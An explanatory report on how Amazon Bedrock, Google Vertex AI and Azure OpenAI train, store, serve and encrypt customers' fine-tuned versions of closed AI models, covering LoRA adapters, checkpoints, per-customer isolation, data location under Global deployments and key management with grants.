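# How Cloud Platforms Hold Customers' Fine-Tuned Copies of Closed AI Models

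## What fine-tuning a closed model produces

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further, on a smaller set of examples, so that its answers suit a particular task. A closed model is one whose developer sells access to it but does not release its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Three large cloud platforms let businesses fine-tune closed models: Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI (which Google documents in 2026 as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, now part of Microsoft Foundry. When a fine-tuning job finishes, the platform has new weights, shaped partly by the customer's examples but much more by the developer's original training.

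### From upload to model name

Suppose a retailer uses Azure OpenAI to create a support assistant that answers in the shop's own style. Under the procedure Microsoft described in June 2025, the retailer's staff write a file of sample conversations, each with a customer's question and the reply the assistant should give. Microsoft's sample file trains a chatbot named Clippy to give correct but sarcastic answers. A fine-tuning job requires at least 10 examples, and Microsoft advises starting with 50 good ones and providing hundreds or thousands for a real application. The staff upload the file, choose a base model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and submit the job.

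Minutes or hours later, the retailer has a tuned model whose name begins with "gpt-4o-2024-08-06.ft-", followed by a long job code. Someone on the staff deploys it, which makes it ready to answer requests, and the shop's software then calls it over the internet. The staff can also download a small results file, but it contains only the training error and accuracy at each training step. Microsoft's list of steps runs from preparing the data to using the deployed model, and the retailer doesn't receive a file of weights at any of them. A job on Vertex AI ends similarly. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* prints a model name and an endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests.

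In the retailer's case, OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft is the cloud host and the retailer is the customer. OpenAI wants to keep its base model's weights secret, because anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without paying for it or following OpenAI's rules. The retailer doesn't want a competitor to read its training examples, which may contain real correspondence with shoppers, or to use the assistant trained on them. It also wants the assistant to keep working.

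The cloud host runs the developer's weights and trains on customers' data, so it has to stop customers from taking the weights and keep each customer's data from everyone else. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, promises in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that a customer's proprietary data never leaves AWS's environment during reinforcement fine-tuning. Google hosts its own Gemini models and Amazon its own Nova models, so a customer fine-tuning one of these has to trust only one company. When the developer and the host are different firms, the developer also has to trust the host with its weights.

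### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model predicts the next piece of text by turning the text before it into lists of numbers and repeatedly multiplying those lists by large tables of weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the host's software runs the model on a batch of the customer's examples, compares its predictions with the answers the customer supplied, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. One full pass through the examples is called an epoch, and a job may run for several.

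Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (code or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Every fine-tuning method produces a changed set of weights.

A fine-tuning job can produce more than one usable set of weights. Azure OpenAI saves a checkpoint at the end of each epoch and keeps the three most recent available when the job ends. Microsoft describes a checkpoint as a fully functional version of the model, which the customer can deploy or use as the start of another job. Customers want the earlier ones because a model can overfit, which means it starts to reproduce the training examples and does worse on anything new. Google Cloud gives each checkpoint of a Gemini job its own endpoint, unless the customer turns on a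 setting named "Export last checkpoint only". That setting switches off the intermediate checkpoints but, despite its name, does not send weights to the customer.

### Adapters and full-size copies

The new weights can take two forms. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, so it produces a complete set as large as the original. The cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, which works only with the base model. The best-known technique for this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

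Take one weight matrix W in the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices: B, of size d×r, and A, of size r×k, where the rank r is a small number that whoever sets up the job chooses. The tuned model uses

W' = W + BA

in place of W. The product BA has d rows and k columns, the same shape as W, so the addition is possible. But the job has to train and store only r(d + k) numbers, against dk for the whole matrix.

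With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, A and B have 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, while W has 67,108,864. The adapter for this matrix is therefore 0.39% of the size of the original. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about half a megabyte and W takes up 134 megabytes. These dimensions are only an illustration, since developers of closed models mostly do not disclose theirs. A real model has many such matrices, and a LoRA job need not adapt all of them, so the adapter can be an even smaller share of the whole model.

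An adapter is no use alone because it only computes a correction to the base model's output. The input to this layer is a list x of 8,192 numbers. The base model computes Wx, and the adapter computes BAx. A reduces the 8,192 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192. The software then adds BAx to Wx.

Any change to the layer has to pass through those 16 numbers, which also limits what an adapter can do. A higher rank eases this limit but makes the adapter larger. Google Cloud's "adapter size" setting lets customers choose a larger adapter, which can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

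Anyone who holds both W and the adapter can also merge them by computing BA once and adding it to W. The merged matrix has 67,108,864 numbers, the same as W, and runs without the separate base model. Merging therefore produces a full-size copy that contains nearly everything the developer paid to train, mixed with the customer's changes, whereas the adapter alone holds little beyond what was learned from the customer's examples.

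### The form each platform documents

Microsoft stated in June 2025 that it uses LoRA to fine-tune Azure OpenAI models, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* included the same statement in May 2026. Microsoft somewhat loosely describes LoRA as approximating the original matrix with one of lower rank, whereas in the formula above the original stays intact and only the change has low rank. Google's adapter-size setting shows that Gemini tuning also uses adapters, though Google does not give the formula there.

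Amazon offers both forms for its own Nova models. In July 2025, AWS began letting customers of SageMaker, its more hands-on service for training models, choose between adapters and full fine-tuning for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro (*Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*). It recommended full fine-tuning for training sets of tens of thousands of records. Bedrock could run adapter-tuned models on demand, but fully fine-tuned ones needed provisioned throughput, which is capacity that the customer reserves. Customers had the same choice with direct preference optimisation, so an outsider cannot tell from the training method which form the weights take.

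In December 2025, AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* announced full fine-tuning for a newer model, Nova 2 Lite. Customers could do supervised fine-tuning on Bedrock or SageMaker, but full fine-tuning only on SageMaker. As of August 2026, AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* still listed both LoRA and full-rank options, and described Bedrock as the simplest route for customers who want minimal setup.

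Documents about training do not show what a platform stores afterwards. A platform that trains an adapter could store it separately or merge it into a full-size copy of the model, and the customer would call it by the same name either way.

### Closed models open to tuning in December 2026

A model can stay on a platform's list of tunable models after its tuning has stopped. As of 30 July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed eight closed models, along with several of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Two of the eight are now closed to new tuning. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku had already closed to new tuning in March, and the image generator Nova Canvas reached its end of life on 30 September 2026. The other six were on neither of AWS's retirement lists in early November.

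Nova's position is less secure than that may suggest. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was deprecating most of its flagship Nova models to concentrate on one new one. Constantin named Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, but none of the four text-producing Nova models that customers can tune. AWS still listed Nova 2 Lite as Active in September.

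On Azure, the most important distinction is between existing and new customers. Microsoft's retirement schedule as of 9 June 2026 covers six tunable OpenAI models, whose base versions were all due to retire between 1 and 16 October. After that, only existing customers may train new versions, until April 2027 at the earliest. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, this was an extension. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote that hundreds of customers used tuned versions of the two models. The post advertised Foundry as the only place to fine-tune them, since OpenAI had moved to close its own fine-tuning service. In May 2026, Microsoft also announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 at "gated GA" (general availability), which implies that customers need approval first.

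| Platform | Closed models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite, Titan Image Generator G1 v2, Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1 | Tunable in July 2026; not on the retirement lists in November |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Closed to new tuning since 10 March 2026 |
| Vertex AI | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Base model in Google's sample tuning code, July 2026 |
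| Azure OpenAI | o4-mini; GPT-4o and its mini version; GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions | Existing customers only since October, if the June 2026 schedule held |
| Azure OpenAI | GPT-5 | Reinforcement fine-tuning with gated access, May 2026 |

The evidence for Google's row is the weakest, since sample code shows that Google intends customers to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash but doesn't give a full list of tunable models. Bedrock may also have gained tunable models since July. AWS's *Model lifecycle* shows that it carried OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by November, but the July list is too old to show whether customers can tune it.

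Even so, the table shows that customers can fine-tune some closed models, contrary to a common simplification. They have fine-tuned OpenAI's closed models on Azure for years. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, contrasted Amazon's new Ergo model with closed models that other companies cannot fine-tune, and named OpenAI and Microsoft among the makers of closed models. The table excludes Ergo because its weights are open. Customers can download them and tune them anywhere, which they cannot do with OpenAI's closed models.

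### Claude 3 Haiku, a case with two companies

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the only closed model on Bedrock's list that did not come from Amazon. Amazon ran the tuning and hosted the results, and it opened the service to all customers on 1 November 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that could fine-tune Claude models.

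Bedrock no longer accepts new fine-tuning jobs for Claude 3 Haiku. It offered the tuning only in its Oregon region, where AWS moved the model to Legacy status on 10 March 2026, and customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on a Legacy model. Customers who had already tuned the model could keep their existing deployments and create new on-demand ones, but AWS urged them to move to another model. Claude 3 Haiku reached its end of life in Oregon on 10 September, and requests to the base model there now fail.

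AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* lists the model as still available in six other regions, including Seoul, Zurich and São Paulo, until 13 or 27 November. Going by the July list, customers could never fine-tune it in those regions. AWS allows a customer and a provider to arrange privately for continued access to a retired model, so an exception is possible.

Bedrock's July tuning list included no other Claude model. Microsoft's June schedule of fine-tuned models included no Claude models, although Foundry sold eight at the time.

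### Distance from the strongest models on sale

Most of the models that customers can tune are old or small by the standards of late 2026. On Azure, the six with scheduled retirement dates are versions from July 2024 to April 2025, and GPT-5, which is gated, dates from August 2025. Microsoft was already selling GPT-5.5 by June 2026, and by early December OpenAI's models on Bedrock belonged to the GPT-6 series, a full generation ahead of the best OpenAI model in the table. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, had arrived on Bedrock and that Amazon planned to use GPT-6.2 Cyber in a service of its own.

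Amazon's newest tunable model, Nova 2 Lite, is a year old and was not the top of its range even at launch. AWS recommended it for everyday work such as customer-service chatbots and document processing, and pointed customers with highly complex tasks to Nova 2 Pro, which is not on the list of tunable models. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, was the smallest model of its generation. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is more recent, but it is not Google's strongest model, and Google has used the Flash name for its faster and cheaper models.

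Release dates and version numbers measure this gap only roughly. They show how far a developer has moved on, but not how much worse the older model is at a given task. An older model may do as well as a new one on the narrow job a customer tuned it for.

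## Where the weights are stored and how they are run

A tuned model appears in the customer's cloud console under a name that the customer's software can call. The cloud host keeps the weights in storage it runs and loads them onto its machines to answer requests. AWS has described much of this arrangement in guides and blog posts. Google published a fairly complete account in 2023, and Microsoft has published only an outline.

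Each host divides its cloud into units that keep one customer's files and permissions apart from another's. Amazon calls this unit an account, and Google calls it a project. On Azure, an organisation has a tenant, which contains its subscriptions and the resources in them. Amazon and Google both call a container of stored files a bucket. The hosts also have accounts and projects of their own, so a model that appears in a customer's console may be stored in one the customer cannot open.

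### Bedrock's model deployment accounts

Amazon keeps the models it sells through Bedrock in what it calls model deployment accounts. Each developer has a dedicated account that it cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon therefore hosted Claude 3 Haiku in an account for Anthropic's models that Anthropic could not access. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, a user quoted older documentation that called the developer's account an "escrow account". According to that documentation, each developer uploaded its models to its escrow account, and a separate Bedrock account had permission to call them.

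Fine-tuning also takes place in a model deployment account. If the retailer from the earlier example used Bedrock, its training file would start in a bucket in the retailer's own AWS account. AWS set out what happens next in January 2025, in AWS's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*:

1. The retailer's staff submit the fine-tuning job from their own account.
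2. Bedrock starts a training job in the model deployment account.
3. The training job takes on a role, which is a set of permissions that the retailer has defined, and uses it to read the training file.
4. The file travels to the job through a network connection inside the retailer's private network.
5. The job saves the new weights in the "model provider AWS account" and encrypts them with a key that the retailer supplies.

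In the last step, "model provider" almost certainly means the model deployment account. The wording is confusing because "model provider" is Amazon's term for a developer, so a literal reading would mean that Anthropic held the weights of every customer who tuned Claude 3 Haiku. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of a talk at Amazon's re:Inforce security conference, places the finished weights in the model deployment account and identifies the Bedrock service team as the owner of the account where models run.

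According to the same summary, a Bedrock service account directs the work, and the training runs on SageMaker inside the model deployment account. That account has one bucket for the base model and another for fine-tuned models. The retailer's account keeps the training data and receives the training metrics, but the weights never pass through it.

Amazon assigns these accounts by model developer, so two rival retailers that tune the same Nova model may have their weights in the same account. The privacy of those weights would then depend on access rules and encryption keys inside the account, not on the boundary between AWS accounts. Amazon does not say whether each customer gets its own bucket.

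According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, a tuned model stays in the Region (Amazon's word for a group of data centres in one area) that handled the customer's request. A customer can run a copy job, which makes a second stored model. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes both originals and copies, and states that AWS manages and stores custom models.

### What AWS means by a "private copy"

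When a customer tunes a model, AWS creates "a private copy specifically for your use", according to its *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*. The AWS FAQ adds that Bedrock makes a separate copy of the base model and trains that copy. Read literally, this means a full-size copy, so a thousand customers who tuned Nova Micro would have a thousand complete sets of its weights. But AWS does not use the words "adapter" or "full-size" in either place.

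Two AWS posts from April 2026 describe a different arrangement for Nova. *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* explains that Bedrock automatically trains adapters for these models. According to *Cost-efficient custom text-to-SQL using Amazon Nova Micro*, Bedrock's on-demand service applies LoRA adapters when it answers a request, "rather than baking them into model weights". A tuned Nova model that runs this way is therefore an adapter, and Bedrock doesn't need to keep a full-size copy of Nova for each customer.

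The FAQ may still be accurate about the training itself. A LoRA job has to run the whole base model to compute its predictions and errors, so the training machines need a complete set of the base weights during the job. That set could be the "separate copy", even if the job saves only an adapter. Alternatively, the sentence may be old, since the same FAQ still lists further training of Titan Text Express, which is not on AWS's July 2026 list of models that customers can fine-tune.

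AWS's promise of a "private copy" thus covers exclusive use but not the form of the weights. The April 2026 posts describe the form for Nova models tuned in Bedrock and run on demand. Full fine-tuning of Nova models on SageMaker produces a complete set of weights by definition. AWS has not stated which form it used for Claude 3 Haiku or uses for the two Titan models, so those customers' "private copies" could take either form.

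### Reserved and on-demand capacity

In January 2025, AWS told customers that they had to buy provisioned throughput, its reserved computing capacity, before they could use a tuned model. According to AWS Community's 2024 conference summary, this capacity is available to a single customer. Bedrock receives a request at its public address with the tuned model's identifier and passes it to the customer's reserved machines, which can read from both the base-model bucket and the fine-tuned-model bucket.

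The use of two buckets does not show whether the fine-tuned weights are stored as an adapter or as a full-size copy. The machines could load the base model from one bucket and an adapter from the other, or load only a full-size copy from the second.

Amazon added a cheaper option on 16 July 2025. Customers could now run tuned Nova models without reserving capacity, provided they had customised them on or after that date (AWS, *Announcing on-demand deployment for custom Amazon Nova models in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). The customer creates a deployment and receives an identifier, which their software puts in each request in place of a base model's name. AWS's *Deploy a custom model for on-demand inference* lists four eligible Nova models, all in the Northern Virginia Region, and Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B in Oregon. It does not list either of the Titan models.

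The prices suggest that customers share the hardware behind the on-demand service. A tuned Nova Micro costs the same per token as the base model. In AWS's example, a company with 100 users sends 22,000 database questions a month and pays $0.80 for the answers, plus $1.95 to store the model. The server AWS rented for the SageMaker training run cost $16.288 an hour, so $0.80 would buy about three minutes. Amazon may use quite different machines to answer requests, but $0.80 a month clearly wouldn't cover a powerful server reserved for one customer.

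Amazon has not said outright that different customers' adapters run on the same loaded copy of Nova, but the price and design together suggest that they do. AWS promises in *Build generative AI applications on Amazon Bedrock* that fine-tuned models run in "isolated environments specifically for your account", which fits reserved capacity well but fits a shared copy less easily. If on-demand customers share a base model, the isolation must come from software that attaches each adapter only to its owner's requests, and Amazon has not explained how it applies the promise to them.

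### Nova models tuned on SageMaker

When a customer tunes Nova on SageMaker instead, SageMaker first saves the tuned weights in an Amazon-managed bucket, which it creates when the customer runs its first training job. To use the weights in Bedrock, the customer sends a command to create a new custom model. Bedrock then checks the files and imports them from the bucket, as AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* describes. The customer has to give Bedrock permission to read the bucket, even though Amazon manages it.

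After the import, a tuned model may exist both as the original files in the SageMaker bucket and as the imported version in Bedrock. Amazon does not say that the import removes the original. If the model was fully fine-tuned, both copies would be full-size. Customers can also skip Bedrock and run a tuned Nova model from a SageMaker endpoint, using sample code that AWS provides.

A full-size copy cannot use a base model that is already running for someone else, so it needs its own machines. That would explain why AWS required reserved capacity for fully fine-tuned Nova models in July 2025.

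### Google's tenant projects

Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), a white paper on Vertex AI, is the most complete published description of how a host stores and runs adapters. Google dated the paper's technical details to 11 July 2023 and warned that they could change. Gemini had not yet been released, so the paper covers an earlier generation of Google's models.

In that design, Vertex AI created a separate tenant project for each customer's project. (A tenant project is one that Google runs on behalf of a single customer, and is unrelated to Azure's tenants.) The retailer's training file would stay in a bucket in the retailer's own project. Google's training machines, inside the tenant project, would load the file and the complete weights of the base model. The job would then train an adapter and save its checkpoints and final version in a bucket reserved for the retailer.

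To serve the model, Vertex AI uploaded the finished adapter to a second bucket, in another per-customer tenant project that belonged to its prediction service. It then connected the adapter to an endpoint in the customer's project. The retailer would therefore own the endpoint its software called, but the adapter would stay in a project that Google ran.

A question from one of the retailer's shoppers then went through these steps:

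1. The shop's software sent the question to the endpoint in the retailer's project.
2. Vertex AI fetched the retailer's adapter from its bucket, or from a cache if it had used the adapter recently.
3. It sent the adapter and the question together to the base-model service, which had loaded its weights when it started up.
4. The service applied the adapter while it computed this one answer, and returned the answer without changing the base model or storing the question.

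Customers shared the base-model service, which held each adapter only during a request, so Google had no reason to build a full-size copy for each customer. Training, however, required the base weights on machines in every customer's tenant project, so complete copies of the base model existed there while the jobs ran. Google's design also separated stored adapters more strictly than Amazon's published design, because each customer's adapters had their own project and bucket.

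It is unclear how much of this design Google still uses. According to its July 2026 tuning guide, customers can still choose an adapter size and get an endpoint for the tuned model, which fits the 2023 design. But neither feature depends on tenant projects or per-customer buckets, so Google could have replaced those without changing anything the customer sees. The white paper is therefore only weak evidence of how Google stores a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash now, though it is good evidence of how Google ran tuned models in 2023.

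### How one base model can serve many adapters

Google's arrangement works because an adapter adds a correction to the base model's result and leaves the base weights alone. Suppose requests from three customers reach a server at about the same time. At a given layer, request i has the input xᵢ, and its owner's adapter consists of the two thin matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ. The server needs to compute

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ)

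for each of the three. The matrix W is the same in every case, so the server can read it from memory once and multiply it by all three inputs in one operation. It then computes each customer's small correction with that customer's own adapter and adds it to the right result. The next layer works the same way.

Sharing W among tuned models saves a lot of memory. In the earlier example, W took up about 134 megabytes and its adapter about half a megabyte. With a thousand tuned models, separate merged versions of this one matrix would need about 134 gigabytes. One shared W and a thousand adapters would need about 0.66 gigabytes, roughly 200 times less.

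The server also doesn't have to keep every adapter in its fastest and most expensive memory. S-LoRA, a research system from 2023, kept its adapters in the server's main memory and copied to the graphics processor only those that current requests needed. Google's use of a bucket and a cache is based on a similar idea. Neither Google nor Amazon names the software it uses for this, so S-LoRA illustrates the technique but is not evidence about either company's system.

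Applying adapters separately does slow the model down. AWS measured the effect on Bedrock in 2026 with a version of Nova Micro that had learned to write database queries:

| Measurement | Tuned model | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first word-piece, cold start (5 runs) | 639 ms | 34% longer |
| Time to the first word-piece, normal operation (50 calls) | 380 ms | 7% longer |
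| Speed of writing after that | about 183 word-pieces per second | 27% slower |

Based on the percentages, the adapter added about 160 milliseconds to the first answer after a quiet period and about 25 milliseconds in normal use. AWS attributes the delay to applying the adapter at request time. It doesn't explain why the delay is so much longer on a cold start, but Bedrock probably has to fetch the adapter from storage first, a step it can skip once the adapter is cached. The cold-start figure is imprecise because it comes from only five runs.

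The slower writing speed is harder to explain by size alone, because the adapter adds only 0.39% to the number of multiplications in the example matrix. But processors are less efficient at many small multiplications than at one big one, and a separate adapter adds small ones at every layer it changes. Google wrote in its white paper that the time to transfer an adapter is typically negligible compared with the time a large model takes to answer. AWS's 7% roughly supports this for normal operation, though any fixed delay is proportionally larger on Nova Micro, which is a small, fast model.

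A host therefore has to choose between speed and cost. A merged copy answers as fast as the base model but needs its own memory even when nobody is using it, while a separate adapter is slower but costs almost nothing to keep ready. The adapter is much cheaper for a customer with a few hundred requests a day. Merging may be worth the memory for a customer that keeps several servers busy around the clock, and a host that sells reserved capacity could reasonably do it. Amazon does not say whether it merges adapters for customers with provisioned throughput.

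Sharing also has a limit, because each adapter depends on the exact weights of its base model. An adapter for GPT-4o does not work with GPT-4.1, so the host has to keep each old base model running as long as anyone uses an adapter made for it.

### What Microsoft has published about Azure

Microsoft explains who controls a model tuned on Azure but gives little detail about how the model is stored and run. It states that it hosts Azure OpenAI entirely on its own servers, with no connection to the developers while the models run, and that customers' fine-tuned models "stay in your tenant". Under its privacy terms, last revised in October 2025, only the customer whose data trained a fine-tuned model may use it.

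The privacy terms are less clear about location. Microsoft promises to store data that customers upload, and data that certain features save automatically, in the customer's tenant and in the same geography as the customer's resource. A geography can include several Azure regions. The sentence about fine-tuned models covers exclusive use, encryption and deletion, but not location. An older version of the text, which the company Gooey.AI reproduced, was stricter and more explicit. In it, Microsoft stated that it stored training data and fine-tuned models in the same region as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource.

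According to Packt's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, a source from outside Microsoft, tuned models are stored in Azure Storage, Microsoft's general file-storage service, and logically isolated by the customer's subscription and credentials, meaning that software rules keep customers apart on equipment they may share. This is a weaker claim than physical isolation, in which each customer has separate machines, and it doesn't establish whether customers have separate storage accounts.

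On Microsoft's support forum, Pochampalli passed on a client's request for a diagram of how Azure protects the client's fine-tuned models (*Is It Possible to Provide a Customer-Specific Architecture Diagram for Deployed Models*). A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that Microsoft does not provide customer-specific diagrams, and offered general designs for private networks instead. The moderator described each customer's instance as logically isolated "within the same service boundary", and also claimed that Microsoft does not store customers' fine-tuned models. That can't be literally true, because Microsoft advertises in its deployment guide that customers can store tuned models in Foundry at no cost. The moderator probably meant that Microsoft doesn't keep them for its own use. A forum reply is weak evidence, but this one shows that a paying customer could not get the design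 by asking for it there.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure leaves out several steps that AWS or Google has described. Its privacy terms and deployment guide do not identify the subscription or account in which training runs, or the one that holds OpenAI's base weights. Microsoft says it trains with LoRA, but not whether it stores the adapter separately, merges it when the customer deploys the model, or lets several customers' adapters share one running base model.

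Azure's prices don't establish whether Microsoft sets aside hardware for each deployment of a tuned model. Storing a tuned model is free, but a deployed one usually incurs an hourly fee, even when no one uses it. The fee could reflect reserved hardware, but Microsoft also offers a Developer deployment type, meant for testing, which runs tuned models without an hourly fee. That would be expensive to offer if each deployment needed its own machines, so the hourly fee may be a commercial choice unrelated to how the model runs.

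### Azure's Global deployments

The largest exception to storage in the customer's chosen area comes from the options that Microsoft labels "Global". A Global Standard deployment is cheaper than a regional one because Microsoft can answer requests wherever it has spare capacity, but the model has to be present in that location. When Microsoft introduced the option for tuned models in December 2024, *Introducing New Fine-tuning Techniques and Capabilities in Azure OpenAI Service* (stevesweetman, 2024), a post by a Microsoft employee, warned that the weights might be outside the selected geography while the model was answering requests. Microsoft's deployment guide also warns that custom weights "may temporarily be stored outside the geography" of the customer's resource.

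As of May 2025, this was the usual case for new models. *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (davevoutila, 2025) describes Global Standard as "the default launch point for all new fine-tuned models". A customer who accepts the default therefore accepts that its weights may be moved to another location.

Training can also move the weights. In the same month, Microsoft released a public preview of Global Training, which let customers in a dozen more regions, from Brazil South to Korea Central, start fine-tuning jobs. According to *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere* (davevoutila, 2025), Microsoft may copy the training data and the resulting weights to another Azure region. Microsoft also makes no promise about where data stays under the Developer deployment type.

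Microsoft does not mention these exceptions in its general statements. In its privacy terms, it writes that a Global deployment affects only where data is processed, and that data at rest stays in the geography the customer chose. It repeats this rule for every type of deployment in its overview of deployment types. The statements are compatible with the exceptions if "at rest" refers to the permanent file and the weights abroad are a working copy that Microsoft discards after use. Microsoft doesn't give this explanation, and it describes the weights abroad as "stored." A customer with a legal duty to keep the model in one place should go by the warning about tuned weights, since it is more specific than the general rule, which covers all kinds of data.

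Suppose the retailer is German and wants its model to stay in the European Union. If it starts a Global Training job from Germany West Central, Microsoft may copy the weights to another region. It can instead use regional Standard training and then a Standard deployment in Sweden Central, for which Microsoft confines data to the region. Microsoft's guide lists Standard deployment in Sweden Central for all six OpenAI models that had retirement dates in October 2026. Standard deployment costs more per request than Global Standard.

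Azure also lets customers deploy a tuned model in a different region from the one where they trained it, or under another subscription or tenant, if the account making the request has rights in both the source and the destination. The request names the original resource as the source. Microsoft does not say whether the destination then keeps its own stored copy or only loads the weights while the deployment exists.

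### The three platforms compared

In the table, "undocumented" means the answer is not in the host's documents discussed above. The Vertex AI column describes the service as of July 2023 and may be out of date.

| Question | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI, July 2023 | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does training run? | In an AWS-run model deployment account, one for each developer | In a Google-run tenant project, one for each customer project | Undocumented |
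| Where are the tuned weights? | In the model deployment account, in a different bucket from the base model | In a per-customer bucket, then in a second one for serving | In Azure Storage, according to Packt; the account is undocumented |
| Does each customer have separate storage? | Undocumented | Yes | Logical isolation; anything more is undocumented |
| Where are they geographically? | In the Region that handled the request | Undocumented | Normally in the resource's geography; Global options may place them elsewhere |
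| What form do they take in storage? | Adapter for on-demand Nova (implied); full-size for fully fine-tuned Nova; undocumented for Titan and Claude 3 Haiku | Adapter | Undocumented, though Microsoft trains with LoRA |
| What runs when a request arrives? | On demand, base model plus adapter; on reserved capacity, undocumented except for fully fine-tuned Nova | Base model plus adapter | Undocumented |
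| Do customers share a running base model? | Implied for on-demand Nova, but not stated | Yes | Undocumented |

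## Encryption and control of the keys

Amazon may keep two rival retailers' tuned models in the same account, and Microsoft separates its customers' models by software rules. Encryption adds a further barrier, because someone who obtains a stored file cannot read it without the key. All three hosts encrypt stored models by default and give customers some way to control the key. But a host has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which limits what a customer gains from controlling the key.

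### Envelope encryption

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn a file into unreadable data, and the same key turns it back. Microsoft encrypts stored data with AES-256, a standard method with keys 256 bits long. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A thief would look for the key instead, so the protection depends on where the host keeps it and who can use it.

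Cloud hosts use two keys, in an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a key service, such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), Google's Cloud KMS or Microsoft's Azure Key Vault. On AWS, storing a newly tuned model works like this:

1. The host's software asks the key service for a data key.
2. The key service checks that the software has permission to use the master key.
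3. It creates a random data key and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted with the master key. Engineers call the encrypted form a wrapped key.
4. The software encrypts the weights with the readable data key, then erases that key from its memory.
5. It stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.

The host's storage holds the model's weights encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a master key. It holds neither key in readable form. To run the model, the software sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks permission again and returns the decrypted key. The software then decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. Azure Key Vault differs slightly in that the software supplies its own data key, and the vault only encrypts and decrypts that key.

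A 256-bit data key is 32 bytes long, while a full-size copy of a model can take up many gigabytes. The key service handles only the data key, and the host can replace a master key by rewrapping the data key, without re-encrypting the model. Whoever controls the master key can also make every stored copy of the encrypted model unreadable, including forgotten copies, by having the key service stop unwrapping the data key. But the key service cannot take back a data key it has already released, or weights that a server has already decrypted.

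### Keys owned by the host and keys managed by the customer

By default, the cloud platform owns the master key. On Bedrock, AWS doesn't charge for this key, but customers can't view it, manage it or audit its use. With a customer-managed key, the customer creates the master key in its own AWS account, decides who may use it and can read a log of that use. AWS charges for customer-managed keys.

A customer-managed key normally sits in the host's key service, so the retailer controls permission to use the key but does not keep it on its own premises. Google Cloud's *CMEK*, a guide to customer-managed encryption keys as of October 2026, describes an exception in which customers keep the master key in an outside system that they run. If that system is unavailable, Google rejects requests for anything the key protects, and access can take up to 10 minutes to return once the key is back. An outage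 at the retailer's key provider could therefore take its shopping assistant offline.

A customer's key may add to the host's encryption or replace it. Microsoft encrypts stored data with its own keys even when the customer supplies one. According to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*, a customer's key adds a second layer over AWS's own encryption for Nova models that customers tune on SageMaker and import into Bedrock. For models tuned in Bedrock, AWS presents its own key and the customer's as alternatives. Whenever a customer's key is used, nobody can read the stored weights without it.

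The key that encrypts a model does not cover everything connected with it. On Bedrock, the training file is in the retailer's own bucket, under the retailer's encryption settings. Google Cloud generally encrypts job names and other descriptive data with its own keys, even when the customer supplies a key for the content, so it is safer not to name a tuning job after an unannounced product. Microsoft uses keys it manages itself to encrypt the system disks of the temporary machines that Azure AI uses for fine-tuning.

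### Bedrock's grants

The encryption key belongs to the retailer's AWS account, but Bedrock trains and stores the model in an account that AWS runs. Bedrock therefore needs permission to use the key. It gets this through a grant, a record in the key service that lets a named party perform certain operations with one key.

When the retailer's staff specify a key for a tuning job, Bedrock creates what AWS calls a primary grant for the new model. Bedrock uses these operations:

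| Operation | What Bedrock uses it for |
|---|---|
| DescribeKey | To check that the key the customer specified is valid |
| GenerateDataKey | To get a new data key, together with its wrapped form |
| Decrypt | To unwrap a data key |
| CreateGrant | To create the primary grant and, later, narrower secondary ones |
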